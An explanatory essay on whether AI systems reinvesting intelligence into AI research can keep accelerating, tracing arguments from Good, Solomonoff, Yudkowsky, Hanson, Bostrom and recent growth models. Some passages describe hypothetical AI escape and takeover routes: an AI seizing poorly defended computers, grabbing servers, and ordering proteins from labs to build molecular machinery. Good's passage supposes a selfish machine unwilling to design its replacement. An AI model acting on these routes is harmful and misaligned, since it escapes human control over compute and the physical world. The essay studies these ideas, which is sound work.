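# Sustained returns on cognitive reinvestment: can intelligence keep paying for more intelligence?

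## What does it mean to reinvest intelligence in making more intelligence?

Some researchers expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, and expect progress to speed up as a result. Designing an AI system takes intelligence, so a more capable system should do it better. The system it helps build should do it better still, and each gain may lead to another for a long time. I. J. Good, a British statistician, made this argument in 1965. Whether the process would continue or stop after a few rounds depends on how much each gain contributes to the next, and people who accept the reasoning still disagree about that amount.

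In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, called that amount the return on cognitive reinvestment. Cognitive reinvestment means using problem-solving ability to gain more of it. Yudkowsky names three forms: more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms.

The AI company Anthropic has described a case of reinvestment that yields more computing power. In a video transcribed by the software developer Willison (2026), the company said that its model Mythos got Claude, its family of AI models, running on AMD's chips in three days. Moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. This is the company's own account, given to potential buyers of its shares. Yudkowsky's example of reinvestment that yields faster computers is an AI that builds a better chip factory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*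 (2026) describes a small test of reinvestment that yields better algorithms. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speed-ups, since they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

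Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in algorithms by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. Anthropic's video gives the example of a model that once took 100 units of computing power to train and now takes 25, a fourfold gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The paper adds that a fuller account would also consider what models can do with their ability to predict text.

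### Three claims under one name

Most argument about this process goes on under the name "recursive self-improvement", and people use the name for at least three different claims:

- AI helps with AI research.
- AI does all of AI research.
- Each gain in AI makes the next one easier, by enough to keep progress accelerating.

Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note on it, they found that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" in all three senses. They write that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any case where better models help to improve models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's piece, reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it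 for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on the definition. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. In the company's own sense, however, "We are not there yet." Clark has since used the term both ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the laboratories compounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels in the technical literature, such as "self-refine" and "self-play", also conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

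One can accept some of these claims and reject others, as Lambert does in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He grants that models are becoming central to building new models. But the strong version, as he describes it, requires a closed loop in which each generation brings bigger improvements than the last and no friction builds up. He expects plenty of friction, and progress that looks more linear than exponential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence of AI assisting research does not show that the assistance reinforces itself, or that the process could run with little human direction.

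Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, divides full automation into milestones. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing all the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. A laboratory at adequacy could therefore run entirely on AI but be slower than it was with its staff.

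Progress would not necessarily accelerate even if AI systems did all the research and each generation got through twice as much of it in a month as the one before. If each comparable improvement takes three times as much research as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the next two take 18 and 27 months. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the next two take 9 months and a little under 7. Progress could also accelerate while people still choose the research questions, so long as AI speeds up enough of the other work.

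METR's researchers decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Here it means, broadly, a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help with the next round. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stricter claim that the growth rate of AI technology keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware, stay fixed. I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" for a runaway sequence of machines designing better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for a more extreme case, in which AI capabilities would become infinite in finite time.

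### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to introduce returns on cognitive reinvestment. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made critical fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms while others escape. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Adding uranium raised k because each neutron had more chances to hit an atom before escaping. Inserting rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

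The team drew one rod out in six-inch steps. Each time, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would not settle. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

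That growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from fission are "delayed", meaning they come from the later breakdown of the fragments rather than from the split itself. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away, so each round of growth had to wait for them. If the prompt neutrons, which come from the split itself, had been enough to bring k to 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each doubling would still have taken about 1,150 generations, but the generations would have been some 1,200 times shorter.

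So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Rounds of AI improvement also differ in length. A new chip factory is slow to build, but an AI system that rewrites its own software or gains access to more servers could use the gain almost immediately. Yudkowsky calls a system "prompt critical" if such quick gains are enough to keep it growing.

He says of the reactor, in a footnote, "No argument by analogy is intended." Unlike uranium bricks, which do not push a cadmium rod back out, a capable agent can look for a way round whatever is slowing it. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, and nobody understands the improvement of cognitive algorithms that well.

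The comparison with a reactor gives us a way to count improvements. In AI, k is the number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. Suppose researchers make 100 improvements, and these lead to others in rounds of equal length.

| k | Improvements in the tenth later round | Total after ten later rounds | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 457 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,100 | rises by 100 a round, without limit |
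| 1.2 | 619 | 3,215 | rises by more each round, without limit |

When k is below 1, the long-run total is the starting number divided by 1 − k, here 100 divided by 0.2, or 500 improvements. The process dies out, but it can still have a large effect. If each improvement raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, the first 100 multiply it by 2.7, and all 500 multiply it by about 145. When k is exactly 1, every round multiplies efficiency by 2.7, which is ordinary exponential growth. When k is above 1, the growth rate rises from round to round, and this acceleration is self-sustaining if no outside input has grown.

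Yudkowsky associates each range of k with a different future. If k is below 1, the result is what he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which AI systems that work on themselves soon run out of worthwhile gains. If k is slightly above 1, as he thinks it is for the world economy, given its roughly exponential growth, the result is "combustion", in which growth gradually speeds up as AI takes on more of the world's mental work. An intelligence explosion requires k to be well above 1 even when only quick gains are counted. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change as AI advances, so a period of self-sustaining acceleration could end when some input runs short.

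Economists describe improvements in AI with percentages because the improvements can't be counted individually, as neutrons can. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged. If a gardener gives tomato plants 1 per cent more water and picks 0.5 per cent more tomatoes, the elasticity of the crop to water is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities in it. As an invented example, if 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.8 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.5 times 0.8, or 0.4. In METR's note, the most uncertain relationship is the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic discovery.

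### Faster progress and easier progress

AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete on their own now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. That is a real acceleration, but budgets and staff may have grown over the same period and could explain it.

Research effort is everything that goes into the search for improvements: human researchers, AI labour and the computing power they use for experiments. Increasing this effort can speed up progress even as improvements become harder to find. For example, a laboratory with 100 researchers might need a year to make one improvement. The next comparable improvement might require 150 researcher-years, which is 50% more effort, but if the laboratory has grown to 300 researchers, it will finish in six months, half the time the first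 one took.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026), of Google DeepMind, uses this distinction to build a criterion for recursive self-improvement based on how much work an improvement takes rather than when it arrives. A system has to help produce its successor, which then has to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer would need, or a larger improvement with the same resources. This has to continue through a sequence of successors.

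Sunehag judges whether improvements are "comparable" by measuring each one against the system that made it, because reaching a fixed level of performance can become easier while surpassing the latest system does not. For example, the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, but that by itself doesn't show whether the next advance will take more or less work than the last one. The work required for each improvement also can't keep falling indefinitely. If an improvement takes ten steps and must always take at least one, the number of steps can fall at most nine times, so a long run of recursive gains has to include larger improvements as well as ones that take less work.

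Progress can speed up without meeting the criterion, and Sunehag describes how this may be happening now. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, recorded 7.38 billion contributions in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. People and AI agents increasingly work together there. AI developers train models on selected code from such public collections. Better AI can therefore add to the training material for the next models and make those models arrive sooner, even while comparable improvements take more and more total work.

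The answer can also depend on whether one counts human or machine work. For example, an improvement might take 1,000 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 hours of machine time, in a laboratory that can supply 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 machine-hours a day. If both kinds of work can happen at the same time, the job takes ten days, because the researchers are the slower part. The successor system needs only 200 researcher-hours for a comparable improvement, but 5,000 machine-hours, so the job takes five days. The successor meets Sunehag's criterion if one counts human work, but not if one counts machine work. The machines are now the slower part, so saving more of the researchers' time would not make the next improvement arrive any sooner.

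## Where did the idea come from, and who first disputed it?

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added that such machines could also take over designing machines. He described the resulting runaway process in 1959, six years before he published the term "intelligence explosion".

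Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained how people might set it off. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only about a million of those years involved human forms. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more than the lizard, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then "unquestionably" develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had. He guessed this would happen in 1978. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but its owners could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing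 larger.

The step from baby to baby Newton is a claim about returns, since it implies that a little extra spending produces a great deal of extra ability. Good saw that this might be wrong, because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business can grow too large. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the book added a more doubtful note at the end of the article, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the doubt applies to any field in which extra intelligence produces little extra progress, and AI research could be one.

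### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few sentences. They amount to two premises and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
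4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the premises, and it is enough to get the process started. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that surpasses them at design should be able to design a better one, given similar time and resources. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

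Step 4 does not follow, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next scores are 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none ever reaches 120. Good's "unquestionably" therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the gains don't shrink too fast, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee.

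Good didn't try to estimate the gains. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

J. S. Hall, who later wrote on self-improving AI, pointed out an earlier gap in the argument if it starts from human-level machines. Given enough time, people may be able to build a machine that equals them, and that machine could then build another equal. It doesn't follow that either people or the machine could build something better, let alone keep doing so without limit. Good avoids this problem by starting from a machine that already far surpasses people, but someone would first have to build that machine.

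### An equation and a deadline

Ray Solomonoff, who studied how to mechanise learning from data, quantified the returns in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The paper set out a series of milestones, one of which was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Nobody had built such a machine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had not managed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

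Solomonoff then asked what would happen once machines could match human computer scientists. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers. According to the first equation, the same money adds more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he took the human one to be doing. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. Together the equations give

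dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth of the community depends on the square of its size, c becomes infinite at a definite date. If one year's spending buys, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, this happens after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to a little over 21, so the date is not very sensitive to the budget. Solomonoff estimated that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. On those figures, a budget of $10 million a year would have been enough to start the 11-year period in 2025.

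He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He settled for predicting that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. The weak point, he acknowledged, was that the cost of computing had to keep falling exponentially. Until then it had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would find more.

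The infinity comes from the second equation, which assumes that every halving of cost takes the same amount of research. If each halving instead took twice as much research as the last, the community with the middle budget would be a little under four times its original size after 11 years, and its growth would settle towards an ordinary exponential. But in an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity should do much more than n times the science, because its parts can share everything they contain, whereas two scientists have to talk to each other.

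In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave a reason for the steps to get shorter. He observed that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that a machine that ran such experiments faster still could help create more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

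Vinge doubted that speed would be enough for the most profound changes. He asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog's mind, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. He also described how the runaway might never happen. Experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed about the brain's computing power. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of it, while others suspected that hardware might be short by a factor of up to ten billion. If the brain was that powerful, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off before computers matched it, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and they would be left with very powerful computers that they could not improve further.

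### Starting small

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already ultraintelligent. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote about a less capable starting point, which he called "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits him with the term and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Such an AI might begin with very little intelligence and reach the human level only after many rounds of rewriting, so its programmers would not have to know how to build a mind as good as their own.

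A program improving its own intelligence would have to keep making gains from a very weak start, and Eurisko had failed at self-improvement despite doing well in other fields.

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. According to Cunningham, it is one of the few terms invented for this process since 1965 that caught on.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reworked Good's argument and made its assumption about returns explicit. In his version, each system creates another that is more intelligent by at least a certain amount. In a 2012 reply to critics, which Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" the key issue. According to this thesis, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. On the scale used above, if a machine that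 scores 100 can design one that scores 110, then the new machine can design one that scores 120, which can design one that scores 130, and so on for as long as the thesis holds.

Diminishing returns would defeat the proportionality thesis but not the rest of the argument. Human-level AI could still exist, a more intelligent system could still follow it, and that system could still design a better one. Suppose intelligence rises from 100 to 110, but those ten extra points allow a design only five points better. If each later gain is also half the one before, intelligence never reaches 120.

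Even if each gain is smaller than the last, people could end up far behind. If a score of 100 first rises by ten points and each later gain is 90 per cent of the one before, the score approaches 200. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. A process that eventually levels off could satisfy that definition.

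The thesis also depends on what the scale measures. A machine might gain ten points on a test each time while the amount of useful research it can do grows by ever smaller or ever larger steps. The relevant returns are gains in the ability to design AI, which a test of general intelligence may not track.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the idea in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

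Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has nothing to do with AI. Tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, as when A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When the circles are short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. UberTool plans to put millions into one of these "storms" of mutual improvement and keep the main results to itself. It will stop only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He wrote that most such storms soon run out, and that no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

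Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be as important as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. But if an innovation really were much larger than farming, why shouldn't its effect be at least as large?

Hanson then gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood sooner than almost anyone how well computer tools could improve one another, and he led a skilled team for years. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

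Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them. He did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he thought that even a demonstration of modern software, brought back in time, would probably have made little difference. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do without such a community if UberTool could not.

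Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a new resource or a change in the competitor's own structure. He used this, together with the advantage that early wins give in later rounds, to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He titled a later post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A better mouse saves an engineer time, but the engineer still thinks with the same brain. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky extended the point to all of history. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, although people could not use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms of thought. An AI could make all of these changes to itself, then use its greater intelligence to make more.

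Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build on their early wins any better than human teams with tools.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a short feedback loop between tools and toolmakers doesn't have to produce runaway improvement. It is weaker evidence about an AI that rewrites itself, because the human brain, the most important part of Engelbart's loop, never changed. Yudkowsky had identified a real difference, but he had no example of a program that had improved its own thinking for long, so he could not show how much the difference mattered.

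They also disagreed about whether the gains would stay in one place. Hanson argued that the winner of a competition leads by more when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and by less when many small choices matter, when competitors can copy one another, or when they buy inputs from one another. One early form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, while the winners in farming and industry did not get nearly so far ahead. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily than it used to, and he expected this to continue.

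Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but expected AI to be a worse case. Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values might have less reason to share. An AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could also defend them against other AIs.

One can agree with Hanson about this and still expect runaway growth, because leaks of information determine who benefits from growth, not whether it continues. A thousand AI companies that copied one another's ideas could accelerate together without any of them pulling far ahead, while a single laboratory that kept every gain to itself could run out of gains within a year. The claim about thousands of small insights goes further, because if each insight is small and slow to find, even an AI that leaked nothing would need a long time to accumulate them.

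Hanson returned to this claim after debating Yudkowsky in person in 2011. He now said the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, rather than insights into particular subjects. If several big general insights remain, the first team to find one might build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does. Hanson expected progress to come mostly from a great many smaller advances.

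### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Hardly anyone had tried to settle such questions with a model. Anders Sandberg, who reviewed models of technological speed-up in 2010, found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Solomonoff's equations covered a growing number of human-level researchers, but not what smarter ones would do. Hanson's 1998 model describes an economy that runs on computer emulations of human brains. That economy doubles in size within months, but it contains no minds smarter than existing humans.

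Yudkowsky wrote his 2013 report to pose the missing question of whether a system that keeps reinvesting improvements in cognition can get sustained returns. He sketched an argument for each of three possible outcomes, which he had matched to values of a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor.

The argument that self-improvement will fizzle starts from the difficulty of search. For most interesting tasks in computer science, a steady rise in performance takes exponentially more computing power, because there are so many possibilities to search and the easy finds run out early. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself therefore gains only log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are base 10, the first result is 3, the second is about 3.0013, and the third is less than a millionth higher than the second.

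The results would level off even if reinvestment were much stronger than in the formula, which adds only three units of work to a thousand. If a result of 3 made the AI three times as effective, it would have 3,000 units for the next round, and the results would run 3, 3.48, 3.54 and level off at about 3.55. The conclusion therefore depends on the logarithm, and anyone who disputes it has to deny that better performance at designing AI requires exponentially more work.

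In a world like that, engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find it wasn't worth the money. Millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy. Chip companies would stop building new factories, because faster chips would do little that the old ones couldn't.

The case for combustion starts from the roughly exponential growth of the world economy. The economy is already full of intelligent people who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, so it is unclear why a change to silicon should make growth explode. Any one AI would be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time most progress in AI would come from the economy rather than from an AI working on itself. Growth would speed up only gradually, because the first AIs would be expensive. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who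 had not confirmed it. The change is gradual only compared with an explosion, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so he concluded that the returns on evolution's improvements to brains had not collapsed. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He combined it with the point that people had achieved so much without being able to upgrade their brains, and concluded that an AI that could upgrade itself should grow much faster.

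In his scenario, the AI starts with the quick gains from better software and more servers. By the time those run out, it is clever enough to predict protein structures. It emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors. The quick gains only have to last until the AI can reach the next source of gains.

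Yudkowsky presented the three outcomes as points on a spectrum and acknowledged that people could dispute whether each argument led to its scenario. He proposed that people on every side write down the curve of returns they believed in, so that the historical record could rule some curves out.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple way to write such a curve in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the work of making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the work that one more unit of intelligence takes. At first people supply most of the work, but as the system becomes more capable it may supply nearly all of it, and then optimization power grows in step with intelligence.

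Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, worked out what follows once the system does nearly all the work. If I is intelligence, R(I) is recalcitrance and A is a constant, the equation becomes

dI/dt = A × I / R(I)

Everything now depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. The table assumes that the first doubling of intelligence takes 12 months.

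| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | First four doublings, in months | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | infinite within 24 months |
| stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential |
| doubles | 12, 24, 48, 96 | the same amount every year |

In the bottom row, progress doesn't accelerate, because the task gets harder as fast as the system gets better at it. If recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence, progress accelerates but falls short of exponential growth. The argument for a fizzle implies a worse case than any row here, in which recalcitrance rises exponentially with intelligence and each gain takes longer than the last.

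Bostrom mentioned Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. But he noted that companies seem to have put more and more resources into developing chips, which could explain the steady pace.

The formula assumes the system works alone, and Hoffman relaxed that assumption. An AI needs hardware, which it can buy, and software, which it may do best to write itself. If the two count equally towards its intelligence, it improves fastest by devoting half its effort to earning money for hardware and half to its own algorithms, whatever the price of hardware. Much of its progress would then come through trade with the rest of the economy, as Hanson expected. The leading project could get far ahead of its nearest rival if developers keep their algorithms secret. If they share or license them, anyone can assemble a leading AI when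 doing so is profitable.

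## When does reinvestment speed up, and when does it slow down?

Yudkowsky's 2013 report contains two small models of reinvestment with opposite outcomes. In the logarithmic model behind his case for a fizzle, an AI keeps reinvesting its results, but they soon stop rising. In the other model, researchers who run on computer chips keep making the chips faster, and computing speed becomes infinite after three years.

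The first model levels off partly because of the logarithm and partly because the AI does its original work only once, then adds only its latest result to it. Suppose instead that the AI does 1,000 new units of work every month and the work accumulates. With base-10 logarithms, the result is 3 after one month, 4 after ten, 5 after a hundred and 6 after a thousand. The result grows more and more slowly, but without limit.

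The chip model starts from the pace of human engineers, who doubled computing speed about every 18 months. Yudkowsky imagines that the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months and makes the engineers twice as fast, so they finish the next 18 months of work in 9. The next two doublings take 4.5 and 2.25 months, and all the doublings together take 36 months. For this to happen, every doubling must need the same amount of research, as in Solomonoff's equations. Experiments and factory construction must also speed up as much as the engineers' thinking does, and the chips must never reach a physical limit.

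Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure, but he did conclude that chip research should go substantially faster if the researchers could use the results to speed up their own thinking. He had once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed chips improving at the usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. But the pace would stay the same only if chip design got harder exactly as fast as the designers got better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that.

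Yudkowsky also argued that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers should have made less than exponential progress, but they didn't. This argument holds only if engineering effort stayed constant, but he noted that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. To separate effort from difficulty, we need an equation that contains both.

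### The standard equation

Most recent models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- **A** is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency, and **dA/dt** is how fast it rises.
- **R** is research effort.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- **λ** (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by only 1.4, because people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work.
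- **β** (beta) is the difficulty parameter. If β is 0, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total.

If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth in A. A keeps growing exponentially only if research effort does too. Jones thought technology had kept growing this way, because population had grown as well. When both A and research effort grow steadily, the percentage growth rate of A is that of research effort multiplied by λ/β, a ratio called the returns to research, or r. If r is 0.5 and effort grows by 10 per cent a year, technology grows by 5 per cent a year. Steady exponential progress in chips is therefore compatible with a β well above 0, and Yudkowsky's argument from the human record fails unless we also know how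 fast research effort grew.

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI supplies all the research effort. Let C be the amount of computing power that runs AI researchers, and hold it fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can do twice as much AI work, so R = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

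Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, so the growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, growth slows as A rises. Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration driven by better AI software alone, with hardware fixed. A larger C makes progress faster but doesn't change the threshold of r = 1.

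In the chip model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so progress never gets harder. Setting β to 1 gives a less extreme example, in which each doubling of A requires twice as large an increase as the one before. If r is 1.2, a doubling of A makes progress 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If r is 0.7, progress becomes only 1.6 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 23 per cent longer.

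| r | First four doublings, in months | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | all doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | each doubling takes longer, but A has no limit |

Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but it makes λ equal to 1.2 in the top row, and λ is usually at most 1 in these models. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 also give an r of 1.2, but each doubling then takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. So processes with the same r can accelerate at very different rates.

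### What counts as a fizzle?

People who doubt an intelligence explosion can expect different futures. Yudkowsky's "fizzle" is a process that converges on a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues use "fizzling out" for any growth slower than exponential, even if it never stops. Steady exponential growth may also look like a fizzle to someone who expects an explosion. The table compares three processes that all start at 1 and double in the first year.

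| Outcome | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: each year's gain is half the last | 2 | just under 3 | just under 3 |
| Unlimited but slowing: A grows roughly as time squared | 2 | 26 | 86 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

The standard equation produces the middle row when λ is 0.5 and β is 1, which makes r 0.5. It produces the bottom row when r is exactly 1, or when r is lower but people keep adding researchers or hardware fast enough. It can't produce the top row because, as Ord points out, diminishing returns of this kind slow growth but never stop it. A ceiling would therefore need some other cause, and Ord lists several candidates: even the best silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what is physically possible, training data may lack information that some skills require, and a system may become too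 complex to improve.

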